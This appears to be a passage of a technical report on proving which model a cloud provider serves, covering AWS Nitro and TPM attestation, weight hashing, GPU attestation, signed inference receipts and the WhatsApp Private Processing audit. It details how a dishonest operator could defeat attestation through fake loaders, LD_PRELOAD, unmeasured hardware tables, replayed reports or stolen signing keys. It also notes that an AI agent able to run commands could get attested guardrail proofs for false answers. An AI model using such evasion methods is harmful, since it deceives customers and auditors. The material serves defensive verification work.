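The second row matters most for the example. A TPM protects only its own record of what started, while the hypervisor also protects the running program. A verifier that approves an enclave image can reasonably expect the same code to be running an hour later, unless an attacker can exploit a flaw in it through the local channel or the program was written to load new code.

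### Releasing a secret only to approved software

An enclave has no storage, so it starts with only what its image contains and must receive everything else through the parent. The provider builds the image and can read any secret in it. The provider can also read any secret that passes through the parent unencrypted.

AWS's answer is its Key Management Service (KMS), which stores encryption keys and uses them on request. Suppose that a different company developed Model A and wants the provider to run it without getting a copy of the weights. The developer encrypts the weights with a data key, encrypts the data key with a master key in KMS, and writes the approved enclave's measurements into the master key's policy. Then:

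1. The enclave's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in its memory.
2. It asks the hypervisor for an attestation document that contains the public one.
3. It sends KMS this document and the encrypted data key.
4. KMS checks the document and compares its measurements with the policy. If they don't match, it rejects the request, as Anjuna's *AWS Nitro Cryptographic Attestation* explains.
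5. If they match, KMS decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key and sends it back.

The parent passes the reply along but can't read it. Replaying a document doesn't help the provider either, since only the original enclave can decrypt the data key that comes back.

This protects Model A's developer from theft. It doesn't alone protect a customer from being given Model B instead, because the provider can run Model B elsewhere without using KMS. To protect the customer, KMS would have to release something whose use the customer can check, such as a key for signing answers. If an auditor sets the policy so that only the approved program gets the signing key, a customer can check an ordinary signature and infer that approved software received the key. This works like a TPM key locked to certain register values.

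The signing key would have to be in an AWS account that belongs to the auditor or the developer. If it were in the provider's account, the provider could edit the policy and add the measurements of Model B's image to the list. AWS allows key services other than KMS, but whoever runs one has to write their own checks on the attestation document.

### No graphics processor in the enclave

Large language models run on graphics processors (GPUs) or similar chips, which enclaves don't have. AWS (2024) acknowledged that enclaves "operate only in the CPU", the main processor, and that this limits their use for larger models. According to AWS's current *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, an enclave still takes only memory and processor cores from its parent. Some GPU instances can't host an enclave at all, including the p6-b200 family, which has Nvidia's B200 chips.

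AWS seems to have decided against changing this. In the 2025 talk, product manager William Yap said that enclaves would start to look like ordinary instances as AWS added more capabilities to them. AWS brought attestation to ordinary instances instead.

A small model can run on a CPU. Chris Renzo, an AWS solutions architect, wrote a guide to running a language model in an enclave, though it carries a warning against production use without additional controls. Larger models are out of reach. Take Amazon Ergo, a model with public weights that Amazon launched in December 2026. PCQuest's *AWS re:Invent 2026* reports that it has 1.1 trillion weights, uses about 55 billion of them for each token and produces over 400 tokens a second on AWS's own service. At one byte per weight, the model would fill 1.1 terabytes of memory. To produce the tokens one at a time at that speed, the processor would have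 to read

$$55 \times 400 = 22{,}000 \text{ gigabytes per second.}$$

A server's main processor typically reads its memory at hundreds of gigabytes per second.

A provider might therefore put only part of its service in the enclave. For example, the enclave could accept the customer's connection, decrypt the question and pass it through the parent to a GPU outside. The provider could send the question to Model B from the parent, and the attestation document would still be genuine and every measurement would match. An auditor who reads the enclave's program has to find out where the model's computation takes place, because the document covers nothing outside the enclave.

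### NitroTPM and whole instances

For large models, AWS offers attestation of the whole instance. It relies on NitroTPM, a virtual TPM that follows the TPM 2.0 standard and that AWS launched in May 2022 (AWS, *Announcing the general availability of NitroTPM and UEFI Secure Boot*, 2022). AWS added instance attestation in September 2025, including for instances with GPUs and AI chips (AWS, 2025). Before that, a provider could set up an instance that kept out its own administrators, but nobody else could verify that it had done so.

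The provider first builds an Attestable AMI, a disk image that comes with reference measurements. When an instance starts from this image, NitroTPM records the boot, and the hypervisor signs an attestation document. According to AWS's *Validate a NitroTPM Attestation Document*, its fields are almost the same as those in an enclave's document, and its certificates lead to the same AWS root. However, the register numbers have different meanings. For example, PCR4 identifies the parent instance in an enclave's document, but is a hash of the boot programs in an instance's document. The verifier can distinguish the two kinds of document because the registers appear under different field names.

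AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* highlights three registers. PCR4 covers the programs that start the operating system. PCR7 covers the policy for Secure Boot, which allows only boot programs with an approved signature to run. PCR12 covers the command line, which is the settings passed to the boot program.

A hash of a boot program can cover a whole disk because the build tools chain the hashes together. AWS's *Attestable AMIs* describes dm-verity, which hashes the blocks of a read-only file system and puts the result in the kernel's command line. The kernel then checks the files against that hash. If the provider replaces the serving program on the disk, the file system's hash changes, so the provider has to change the command line to match, which changes the measurements.

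PCR7 has the same weakness as an enclave's PCR8 because it depends on who signed the software. AWS notes that old images signed with the same certificate keep passing until the company replaces the certificate. A provider could therefore go back to the image that served last year's release and still match a policy that checks only PCR7.

PCR0 and PCR1 never change on an AWS instance. On an ordinary computer they record the firmware and its settings. AWS controls the earliest boot code on its instances, and it keeps both values constant so that it can update this code without making every customer's reference values out of date. A verifier therefore can't use them to tell which version of the firmware ran or whether AWS has changed it. The provider can't exploit this, because it can't replace that code, but the verifier has to rely on AWS for the first stage of the boot.

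An attested instance is also much less sealed than an enclave. It has a network connection and storage, and some images also allow logins. Yap recommended leaving remote-login software out of the image rather than disabling it, and installing only the programs the job needs. He also advised adding a firewall and making all storage read-only. Any remaining administrative commands should require authentication and be logged.

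The verifier has to check that the provider did all this. The measurements, like those of any measured boot, miss changes made after boot, so AWS's *Amazon EC2 instance attestation* goes a little too far in saying that customers can compare them to validate that only software they trust is running. According to AWS's page on Attestable AMIs, a later change affects the measurements only if it persists and the instance restarts. Someone therefore has to read the image's contents to know whether it prevents the provider from gaining access.

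An attestation's measurements are easier to interpret if outsiders can rebuild the image. The forum post *AWS Announces EC2 Instance Attestation; Day one support for NixOS* presents a tool that makes Attestable AMIs bit-for-bit reproducible. An auditor with the source files could build the same image, compute the reference values and compare them with the provider's.

### Trusting AWS

All of this depends on AWS being honest. AWS designed the chips, wrote the hypervisor and runs the certificate authority, so it could sign a document with Model A's measurements for an enclave that never existed, and the document would pass verification. Wilson (2026), a vice president at Amazon, acknowledges in his slides, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, that confidential computing, the protection of data while a machine processes it, "fundamentally requires trust".

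Wilson also gives reasons for that trust. AWS says it built the system so that nobody, including its own staff, can log in to the underlying servers or read an instance's memory, and it has added access restrictions to its service terms. NCC Group, a security company, reviewed the design in 2023 and supported AWS's claims. In 2026 AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, whose code comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that virtual machines can't leak data to each other or interfere with each other.

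The proof covers how the code behaves, but a verifier can't tell from outside whether a particular server is running that code. The properties Wilson lists are about isolation, and none of them guarantees that AWS's certificate authority will never certify a false report.

In the example, trusting AWS is still a reasonable bet. AWS would risk its reputation with a very large number of customers by helping one of them, the provider, save money on Model A. The provider controls the keys for its TLS certificate and signed log, but it can't produce the attestation signature itself.

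The argument fails if AWS is the operator. AWS sells answers from many models, including Ergo, through its Bedrock service. ETV Bharat's *Amazon Unveils Ergo AI Model* (2026) reports that AWS has also introduced smart routing, which judges how hard a question is and sends easy ones to cheaper models. AWS advertises this feature. But if a customer suspected AWS of secretly sending questions to cheaper models, a Nitro attestation document would prove roughly as much as a provider's signed log, because AWS would be signing a statement about itself.

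A signature from another company's hardware would be more independent. Some AWS instances use AMD processors with SEV-SNP. According to AWS's *Attest an Amazon EC2 instance with AMD SEV-SNP*, the instance requests its attestation report from the processor, and the report contains a hash of the virtual machine's initial memory. AMD's certificates authenticate the signing key, so an auditor examining AWS's own service would rely on AMD instead of AWS, although AWS would still have the processor in its building.

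## Does the measurement cover the model's weights?

An attestation report from AMD, AWS or a TPM usually covers the firmware, the kernel and the serving program that a machine started with. It usually leaves out the model's weights, because the serving program reads them from disk after the machine boots.

If two machines run the same approved serving program, the provider can put Model A's files on one and Model B's on the other, and the machines' measurements will still match. A customer using the second machine receives a valid report, along with answers generated by Model B.

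For the attestation to cover the weights, some program has to hash them and include the hash in the data the hardware signs. The obvious candidate is the loader, the part of the serving software that reads the weights into memory.

### The dishonest loader

Let $P$ be a register's value once the kernel is running. The kernel measures the loader and extends the register with the measurement, $m_L$. The loader then hashes the weights, extends the register with that hash and loads the model. The provider wants to serve Model B, so it writes a second loader, with measurement $m_D$, that extends the register with Model A's hash, $h_A$, whichever model it loads.

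| Loader | Weights it loads | Hash it sends | Final register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Model A | $h_A$ | $H(H(P, m_L), h_A)$ |
| Honest | Model B | $h_B$ | $H(H(P, m_L), h_B)$ |
| Dishonest | Model B | $h_A$ | $H(H(P, m_D), h_A)$ |

The dishonest loader's entry for the weights, $h_A$, is identical to an honest loader's because the register accepts any number. Only the loader's own measurement differs, and the kernel took that before the loader ran. Without that measurement, the honest loader with Model A and the dishonest one with Model B would both have produced $H(P, h_A)$.

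Measuring the loader isn't enough if the provider supplies the list of approved loaders, since $m_D$ may be on it. An independent inspector has to confirm that the loader hashes the same weights it loads, and check where it gets its settings. If even an honest loader copies the hash from an unmeasured settings file, the hash doesn't prove which weights were loaded.

All the methods below depend on inspected code of this kind. They differ in when the hashing happens and what the operator can change afterwards.

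### Building the weights into the image

The simplest method is to put the weights in the image the machine boots, so that the ordinary boot measurement covers them. In a Nitro Enclave, for example, different weights in the image file would produce a different PCR0.

Li, Ma and Yan (2026) tried this with a small model in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) isolate a whole virtual machine from the company that runs the server. They also sign quotes of registers that work much like PCRs. The service combines a public model of 0.6 billion weights with a private adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises the model for one task. The serving program and the files it needs are in one read-only image, which the machine measures at boot. The adapter arrives separately, encrypted, and its owner releases the key only after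 checking the quote. The customer makes the same check before sending a question.

Li and colleagues booted the approved image three times, and both parties accepted it each time. They then booted a modified program that still reported the old program's name, and then a machine with altered boot settings. The checks rejected both because the measurements had changed, and neither the key nor a question was sent. The modified program resembles the dishonest loader in the table because its measurement showed that the name it reported was false.

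Two tampered boots are a small sample, and the researchers chose the changes themselves. The cloud company's platform also reported that its security version was out of date. A policy requiring an up-to-date version rejected all six quotes it checked, so the researchers had to accept the outdated status to run the experiment.

This method suits small models. The public model's files took up 393 megabytes of a 649-megabyte image, while Kimi K2, a large open model, takes up 554 gigabytes. Changing the weights also requires a new image and new reference values, and changing a driver requires rebuilding every model's image.

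### Hashing the weights at start-up

A provider can instead keep one image for all its models and have the measured loader hash the weights when it loads them and add the hash to a register, as in the table. Sokolov's emulated test put a digest for a model in a register this way, but did not measure a real model.

Registers are poorly suited to recording which model is in use. If a machine loads Model A in the morning and Model B in the afternoon, the register accumulates both hashes, and a quote taken afterward doesn't show which model answered a given question. A quote taken before Model B was loaded won't include its hash.

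The loader also has to load exactly what it hashed. Li and colleagues tested this on a system with writable files by replacing the public model's weights just after the hash check. The first version of the loader gave the serving software the files' location on disk. The check passed, but the software opened the replaced files and all 180 answers changed. The second version passed on the same bytes it had hashed, and all 180 answers stayed the same. Both versions were safe on a read-only image. The median time to load the model was 5.6 seconds with the first version and 6.2 seconds with the second, a difference too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between boots.

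The alternative to a register is to let attested code sign the hash. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, do this for a service that answers questions about several people's confidential data. The model runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and memory the rest of the host can't read or change. Code inside it hashes the weights once at start-up, and the TEE signs the result with the verifier's nonce:

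$$\sigma_M = \mathrm{Sign}(H(\text{weights}), \text{nonce})$$

The service reuses the hash for every later answer. Hashing took 58 to 65 seconds for three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. If the model with 8 billion weights used two bytes per weight, the service hashed it at about 0.27 gigabytes a second. At that rate, Kimi K2 would take over half an hour. Hashing on the graphics processor, as Gan and Ghodsi do, should be much faster.

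The signature shows only that some code in a TEE had this hash signed. A verifier also has to check the measurement of that code, because a dishonest loader could have one model's hash signed and load another model. The hash describes the weights at start-up, so whoever inspects the code has to make sure that it can't load others later.

### Checking every block as it is read

Tinfoil (2026), a company that serves open models from TEEs, puts the check in the kernel. Its tool, Modelwrap, relies on dm-verity, the Linux feature that AWS's attestable images use to protect the operating system's files. It works like this:

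1. Modelwrap downloads a fixed version of a model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights, and packs the files into a read-only disk image.
2. It cuts the image into blocks of 4,096 bytes and builds a Merkle tree over them.
3. Tinfoil writes the tree's root hash into a configuration file and puts that file's hash on the kernel's command line. The processor measures the command line at boot, as Tinfoil's *attestation architecture* explains.
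4. Whenever the serving program reads part of the weights, the kernel hashes the block and follows the tree up to the root. If the result doesn't match, the read fails.

The boot measurement therefore covers the weights before the machine has read any of them. If the provider at any time replaces Model A's files on the disk with Model B's, the serving program gets an error. The program needs no changes because the kernel does all the checking. A related feature, described on the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, applies the same kind of check to single files instead of whole disks.

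The tree takes up little space. One block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the hashes add about 1/128, or 0.8%, to the size of the image, which agrees with what Tinfoil measured. For Kimi K2 the number of blocks is

$$\frac{554 \times 10^9}{4{,}096} \approx 135 \text{ million},$$

which lies between $128^3$ and $128^4$, so four levels of hashes connect any block to the root.

The larger drawback is the added time. By Tinfoil's own figures, packing Kimi K2, which it has to do only once, took 13 minutes and 25 seconds. Loading a model from a fast disk took about 80% longer with the checks, and this delay recurs whenever a server starts. Once the weights are in the graphics processor's memory, the kernel no longer reads them from the disk, so the checks add no further delay but also no longer protect the weights.

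Anyone can run Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) on the same public version of a model and compare root hashes. The hashes match only if the images are identical byte for byte, so *modelwrap* fixes the exact versions of the packing tools. It also ignores the description of the hash tree stored on the disk, which the operator could have altered, and derives those details from attested values instead.

Modelwrap guarantees what is on a disk, but not the model name that customers see. The sample configuration in Tinfoil's *Model weights* sets the root hash and the public name separately in the command that starts the server. The provider in the example could therefore mount Model B's disk and label it "Model A". The measurement also covers the label, so an auditor who reads the configuration and looks up the root hash will discover that the disk holds Model B, but a customer who only sees that the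 attestation is valid won't.

I think this is the best of the methods for a large model with public weights. It leaves no gap between checking a file and reading it and works with standard serving software, and outsiders can recompute the reference value.

### Attesting the graphics processor

The weights then have to move from the main processor's protected memory to a GPU. With an ordinary GPU, the operator could defeat the earlier protections by overwriting Model A's weights in the GPU's memory after the last check, or by reading a customer's questions there.

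Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode that isolates their memory and encrypts their traffic to and from the main processor. According to NVIDIA, each chip has a private signing key that is fused into it at the factory and that no software can read. The GPU uses this key to sign a report on its state. NVIDIA's attestation service then checks the report and the measurements from the AMD or Intel processor, and compares both with known good values. No one should send the machine a secret, such as the key to encrypted weights, until these checks have passed.

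The verifier needs both reports. The processor's report can't show whether the GPU is genuine and in the protected mode. The GPU's report covers its hardware, firmware and mode, but not the model or the program that feeds the GPU, so the verifier still relies on the measured loader to copy the right weights across.

On Tinfoil's machines, the measured boot code checks each GPU and stops the boot if a check fails. A customer who recognises that code in the processor's report can infer that the GPUs passed, without checking a separate GPU report.

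The check normally happens once, at start-up, so it doesn't slow down individual answers. Running the model in protected mode does slow them slightly. NVIDIA tested this with Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on its HGX B300 hardware. The number of tokens produced per second fell by 1.0% to 3.6% with long questions and by 2.0% to 7.5% with shorter ones. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and its published table leaves out the delay before the first token, but the results are in line with earlier benchmarks cited by Duddu and He, which found an overhead below 7%.

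### What else decides the output

Even with Model A's exact weights in an attested GPU, the provider can change what the customer gets.

| What affects the answer | What the provider could do | What the measurement should cover |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric precision | Round the weights to 4 bits after the hash check | Any conversion step and its settings |
| Adapter | Add one that shortens answers, or switch off one that the customer paid for | The adapter's weights and its scale |
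| System prompt, the hidden instructions before a conversation | Tell the model to answer briefly | The text of the prompt |
| Template, which arranges the conversation into the format the model expects | Drop the earlier messages | The template file |
| Sampling settings | Limit the length of answers or of the reasoning | Default values and limits |
| Routing | Send easy questions to Model B | The routing program and its list of models |

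Li and colleagues provide evidence on two of these. They ran the same model and adapter on a GPU with 16-bit weights and on an ordinary processor with 4-bit weights. The two setups produced different text for 90 of 400 dialogues. Accuracy fell only from 62% to 60%, so a customer would probably not notice the change. The hardware and software also differed, so rounding the weights may not explain all of the differences in the text.

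An adapter can be present and have no effect. In each part of the model that it modifies, the adapter adds a correction to the ordinary result:

$$f(x) = W_0 x + \lambda B A x$$

Here $W_0$ is the original model's weights, $A$ and $B$ are the adapter's, and $\lambda$ is the adapter's scale, which was 2 in normal use. If $\lambda$ is set to 0, the loader still loads the adapter and the adapter's hash is still correct, but the second term is zero. Li and colleagues compared 144 pairs of answers. Every answer matched the one given without an adapter when the scale was 0, and every answer differed when it was 2. A hash of the adapter's file therefore doesn't prove that the adapter affected the answer if the operator can change the scale.

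The system prompt is easy to include. Duddu and He hash it together with the inputs, the model's hash and the answer. In their service, a second model checks each answer for confidential details and rewrites the text if it finds any, so some of the text customers receive comes from a different model than the one that answered the question. A verifier should therefore follow an answer to the end of the process. The service signs a separate statement about each step, which lets the verifier tell when an answer was rewritten.

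Tinfoil compiles its routing list into the router, a program that runs in its own enclave and passes each question to a machine with the requested model. Changing the list changes the router's measurement. However, the list links each model's name to a public code repository, and the router accepts machines that match the repository's latest release, so a new release could specify Model B's root hash without changing the router's measurement. Tinfoil records every release in a public log, but only someone watching the log would see the change.

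### An audit of WhatsApp's private AI

An audit of WhatsApp shows how much a serious team can leave out of a measurement. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that its owner, Meta, can't read them, but a feature that summarises messages with AI could easily expose them to Meta. Meta therefore built Private Processing, which runs the models in TEEs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs. WhatsApp's app checks the attestation before it sends any messages.

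Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine the system before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes the review, which took six consultants most of February 2025. They had the full source code and assumed that the attackers could be Meta's own engineers with physical access to the machines. Such engineers would be in a position close to that of the dishonest operator in the example, although the aim was to protect messages rather than to prove which model ran.

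Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's Private Inference and found 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* explains four of the eight.

**Environment variables.** The system loaded a settings file after the hardware had taken its measurement. The file could set environment variables, which programs read when they start, including LD_PRELOAD, which makes a program load an extra code library first. An insider at Meta could have used LD_PRELOAD to run code that copied every message to another server while the attestation stayed valid. In the example, the provider could use it to make an approved loader skip its hash check. Meta now restricts the characters allowed in these settings and blocks dangerous variables such as LD_PRELOAD.

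When a virtual machine boots, the hypervisor gives it ACPI tables, which describe the available hardware. The measurement didn't cover these tables, so a malicious hypervisor could have described a fake device that needed access to protected memory, and the virtual machine would have granted it. The operator could then have read messages or keys while the attestation remained valid. Meta wrote a new boot program that verifies the tables' signatures, so that tampering changes the measurement.

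AMD regularly fixes flaws in the firmware that protects these virtual machines, and researchers have shown how to extract keys from older versions. WhatsApp's app did check the firmware version, but it relied on the number in the attestation report, and compromised firmware could report a newer version than its own. AMD also states the version in the certificate for the processor's signing key, and the firmware can't forge that certificate. The app now checks the certificate and enforces a minimum version.

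**Freshness.** The attestation report contained no timestamp and no random number from the app. An attacker who broke into one TEE once and copied its report and TLS keys could have set up a fake server anywhere and shown the old report to every user from then on. Meta now includes in the report the random number that the app sends at the start of each TLS connection, which ties the report to that connection.

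Two of the other four high-severity issues matter a great deal for the example. The machines that ran the language models didn't verify the attestation of their GPUs, and outsiders couldn't rebuild the software images from source code. Meta has fixed the first problem but only part of the second. In the other two issues, the app accepted any genuine AMD processor, including one that an attacker had taken away and tampered with, and a flaw in the public log of approved software could have hidden some images from researchers.

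Some of the minor findings concern the model files directly. Meta stored its models in a format called pickle, which can run code when a program opens the file, so a change to the "weights" could have changed the software as well. The check of secret files against the public log could also fail without raising an alarm. Meta fixed both problems. The hashes of secret files also didn't record how the files were arranged. The report's summary lists this problem as resolved, but its table lists it as unresolved.

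Before launch, Meta resolved 16 of the issues and partly resolved four. It chose not to fix eight, all of low or informational severity, and gave its reasons. Trail of Bits says in the blog post that Meta patched the vulnerabilities that compromised WhatsApp's privacy. But two of the eight high-severity issues, the missing link to Meta's own processors and the images that nobody could rebuild, were only partly resolved.

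Trail of Bits blames the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, and says that Meta would have found many of the bugs by testing how the system reacts to bad input. But before the fixes, a customer who checked the attestation would have seen a correct measurement and a valid signature in every one of the attacks on unmeasured settings and hardware tables. Finding the problems took experts 12 weeks with full access to the code, which an ordinary customer will never have.

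### When the weights are secret

All the methods for including weights require comparing the measurement with a reference value. Anyone can compute that value for an open model. If Model A's weights are secret, only its developer can compute it, so the customer can't check which weights the hash represents.

Such a hash still has some use because, as Tinfoil points out, it lets customers confirm that they are getting the same model every time. If the provider switches from Model A to Model B in June, the hash changes in June. Silently substituting a 4-bit copy would also change the hash, if the provider rounded the weights before hashing them. But a provider that has served Model B from the first day can publish Model B's hash as Model A's, and it will always match. A changed hash is also ambiguous, because it could mean a switch to Model B or an improved version of Model A.

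Someone other than the provider therefore has to confirm that the hash belongs to Model A. If a different company developed the model, that company can publish the hash without publishing the weights. Otherwise, the provider can let an auditor inspect the weights. Meta records hashes of its secret files in a log kept by Cloudflare and shows the files only to contractors who have signed confidentiality agreements, so customers rely on what those contractors report.

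An auditor can also learn about secret weights without seeing them, by testing the attested service and publishing the scores beside the hash. Output tests are more useful with attestation because, without it, the provider could send an auditor's questions to a different model. If the measurement covers the routing program and the weights, and an inspector has found no code that sends auditors to a different model, the auditor and the customers are using the same one. The scores don't prove that this is the model the developer calls "Model A", but customers can use them to judge what they are buying.

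A provider can keep its weights secret and still publish the serving program's source code and make the build reproducible, as Tinfoil says it has done with its system image. Hess and colleagues recommend that Meta at least publish source code where it can and work towards reproducible builds. Without a reproducible build, a researcher can read the code but can't confirm that the measurement in the report matches that code.

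There is no equivalent for the weights. In practice, no outsider can repeat a large training run and get the same weights, so even a published training recipe wouldn't let a customer recompute Model A's hash. If the company that developed Model A also serves it, customers can only learn that the hash is Model A's from the company or from someone it has allowed to inspect the weights.

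## How is a single answer tied to the attested model?

If Model A's weights are public, an attestation can show that a machine loaded exactly those weights, but not that the machine produced a particular answer. The provider could keep one attested machine running Model A, show its attestation report to every customer, and generate the answers with Model B on a different machine. To rule this out, the verifier needs a signature that covers the answer and can be traced to the measured software.

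The measured software can tie an answer to the attested model in two ways. It can put a hash of the request and answer into a hardware report, so the hardware signs a new report for every answer. Or it can create a signing key, have the hardware attest that key once, and then use the key to sign each answer.

### A hardware report for every answer

Nitro attestation documents and TPM quotes both have room for data chosen by the software that requests them. In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) use this space to prove that a company checks its AI agent's answers with a guardrail, a program that screens the agent's output for harmful or false text. Users can't see whether a company runs the guardrail it advertises, so Jin and colleagues put the guardrail in a Nitro Enclave, inside an open-source wrapper program that handles everything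 the agent receives and sends.

For a question $x$ and an answer $r$, the wrapper computes

$$d = H(x, r)$$

and requests an attestation document with $d$ in the user data field. The user checks the document's signature and certificates, compares the enclave's measurement with one computed from the public code, and then hashes the question and answer to see whether the result equals $d$. The last check depends on the measurement, because the hypervisor signs whatever value the enclave's software supplies. The user can rely on $d$ only because anyone can read the approved code and see that it hashes the real question and answer.

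Jin and colleagues simulated three attacks. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the attestation document in 100, and the answer in another 100. The checks caught every change. These attacks are easy to catch because each one alters something that a hash or signature covers. The tests confirm that the verification code compares the right values, but they don't show that the wrapper has no flaws.

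The agent's model was GPT-5.1, which the enclave reached through an outside service. The attestation document therefore covers the guardrail and the code that calls the model, but not the model itself. With suitable TLS checks, the enclave can establish that it reached the right company's service, but that service could still answer with a cheaper model. To expose Model B, the program in the enclave would have to run the model itself, and the measurement would have to cover the weights too.

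The agent is private and enters the enclave after the measurement, so Jin and colleagues warn that it must not be able to run commands there. An agent that could run commands could request a genuine attestation document containing the hash of Model B's answer. In their demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the hash covered only the answer, so a company using that version could show a customer of Model A an attested "No" as the reply to a different question.

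Vinjam and Narukulla (2025), in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, propose a similar certificate based on a TPM. For each answer, the software assembles a record with the time, hashes of the question and answer, a hash of the list of weight files, the device's identity, the numerical precision and the version of the serving software. It passes this record to the TPM as the requester's data for a quote, and the TPM signs it together with the PCR values. An auditor then:

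1. checks the endorsement key's certificate against the TPM manufacturer's root certificate;
2. checks the quote's signature with the attestation key;
3. compares the PCR values with those of an approved system image;
4. compares the hash of the weight files with the one the model's developer published;
5. hashes the answer and compares the result with the record.

These steps are incomplete. The first two use different keys, and the auditor must also establish that both are in the same TPM. No step checks the question's hash, although the record contains it. The record also has a timestamp where a verifier would normally put a nonce, so a customer has to trust the machine's clock to tell a new certificate from a stored one. A verifier could fix all three problems. Vinjam and Narukulla only propose the design and give no timings for it, though Sokolov's emulated test included the basic step.

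### A key that the hardware attests once

With the second method, the measured program generates a key pair when it starts. It puts the public key in a hardware report and keeps the private key in protected memory. It then signs each answer with the private key, so a customer can check any number of answers against the one report.

This resembles log signing, except that the provider doesn't hold the key. If the approved program signs only answers it generated with Model A, the provider can't get a signature on an answer from Model B. That largely addresses Song's objection that a signed receipt comes from the party under suspicion. Song also objects that attestation requires customers to trust the chip manufacturer's root keys, its firmware and its defences against side-channel attacks (which extract secrets from traces such as timing). The method also depends on particular GPUs, and Song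 notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

Duddu and He measured both methods in their service for confidential data, on an Intel processor with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. In one application, hashing the data and getting hardware reports added 0.07% to 0.13% to the running time. An attested key added only 0.003% to 0.005%, roughly 24 times less. The percentages are small partly because the service takes over ten seconds to generate and check an answer. In another application, the work took 6.1 to 10.9 milliseconds per participant with hardware reports and 0.42 to 0.62 milliseconds with a key.

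Hardware reports took longer on Nitro, where Jin and colleagues measured 97.8 milliseconds to produce one and 5.1 milliseconds to verify it. That is about 4% of the two to three seconds their enclave needed for an answer, so a person chatting with the agent would hardly notice. Running the agent in the enclave caused a larger delay, slowing its answers by 25% to 38%. The rented machine cost 19.2 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for a small machine that could run the agent without an enclave.

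At 98 milliseconds per report, an enclave that produces reports one at a time can make about ten a second, which would matter more to a busy service. Duddu and He avoid this limit by hashing many answers into a Merkle tree and putting only the root in the report. If a service gives a thousand answers a second and requests one report a second, each customer waits up to a second longer and receives ten extra hashes to connect their answer to the root. These hashes don't reveal other people's answers if the program mixes a random value into each answer before hashing it.

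| | Hardware report per answer | Attested key |
|---|---|---|
| What signs the answer's hash | The hardware's attestation key | A key in the measured program's memory |
| Measured cost | 97.8 ms per report on Nitro; 6.1 to 10.9 ms per participant on Intel | 0.42 to 0.62 ms per participant on Intel, plus one report at the start |
| What the customer checks each time | A whole report | One short signature, after checking the report once |
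| What an intruder in the program can do | Get false answers signed while the access lasts | Copy the key and sign false answers elsewhere |

The last row shows the main reason to use the slower method. Suppose the provider finds a flaw that lets it run its own code in the enclave for a minute. With hardware reports, it can get false answers signed only during that minute. If the enclave uses an attested key instead, the provider can copy the key and sign Model B's answers on any machine, and customers will match those signatures to a genuine report for Model A.

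A service can limit the damage from a stolen key by replacing its key often. If the program makes a new key every hour and customers reject reports more than an hour old, a stolen key soon becomes useless for signing live answers, and the service needs only one extra report an hour. The thief can still use the old key to sign backdated answers, which only an independent timestamp would expose.

For a chat service, an attested key that is replaced often seems the better choice. A separate hardware report for each answer makes more sense when a single answer matters a great deal, such as a loan refusal, and a delay of a tenth of a second is acceptable.

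### The Attested Inference Receipt

*Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) proposes a common format for the second method. It is one person's internet draft, not a standard. The July 2026 version is marked as work in progress and expires on 6 January 2027.

An AIR receipt covers one request to one model. It has 16 required fields and two optional ones, and is typically smaller than a kilobyte. The main fields are:

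| Field | Content | What a verifier can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Model name and version | Text chosen by the operator | Nothing |
| Model hash | Hash of the weights, or of a list of the model's files | A known hash of Model A |
| Request and response hashes | Hashes of what the program received and sent | The customer's own copies |
| Attestation document hash | Identifies the hardware report | The report itself |
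| Measurements | Copies of the register values | The same report |
| Time | When the program finished, by its own clock | Nothing |
| Nonce (optional) | A random number from the verifier | The number sent, if the verifier kept it |
| Sequence number | A count of receipts since the last restart | Nothing |

Tsyrulnikov emphasises that the signature on a receipt proves only that the program made the statements in it. The measurements in the receipt are copies written by the program, so they too are only claims until the verifier gets the hardware report and compares them with the originals.

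The signing key must also be tied to the attestation. On Nitro, the program generates the key inside the enclave and puts the public half in the attestation document's user data field. On Intel TDX, the quote has only 64 bytes for such data, so the program fills them with a hash of the key, a nonce and several other values. The key must sign only AIR receipts. Otherwise someone might be able to pass off a signature made for another purpose as a receipt.

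To get proof of the hardware, a verifier has to obtain the report, check that it contains the receipt's key, compare every measurement and judge whether the measured software is acceptable. It also has to reject debug mode and use a nonce or a record of past receipts to catch replays. A verifier that checks only the receipt and its signature has in effect checked a signed log entry, and Tsyrulnikov forbids presenting that result as evidence about the hardware.

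He is also open about what a fully checked receipt leaves unproven:

- The hashes identify a request and a response, but they don't prove that the model produced that response from that request. For this the verifier relies on the measured program.
- The model hash identifies files. It doesn't prove that the program loaded them, and rounding or other optimisations can make the running model differ from the files.
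- The hardware usually makes its report when the program starts, so the report doesn't show when a particular answer was generated.
- The receipt covers only the main processor's protected environment. Even on a machine with a protected GPU, a company must not present it as evidence about the GPU.
- A nonce shows freshness only to the party that chose it. An auditor who arrives later can't use it that way.

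The receipt also has no field for the sampling settings and no separate hash for the system prompt. Tsyrulnikov considers adding both in a future version, but the program would still be self-reporting them.

The most serious gap for the example is the one involving GPUs. Cyntrisec, Tsyrulnikov's company, has built a demonstration and tried it on three platforms, including one with an NVIDIA H100, but has implemented the full check of key, report and measurements only for Nitro Enclaves, which have no GPU and so can't run a large model. On the other two platforms, the evidence for the key is in a different document from the one the receipt identifies, so Tsyrulnikov treats those receipts as signed log entries.

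Hashes can also reveal private answers. If the answer is "yes" or "no", anyone who sees the receipt can hash both words and find the match. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this, but then an auditor needs that value to check the receipt.

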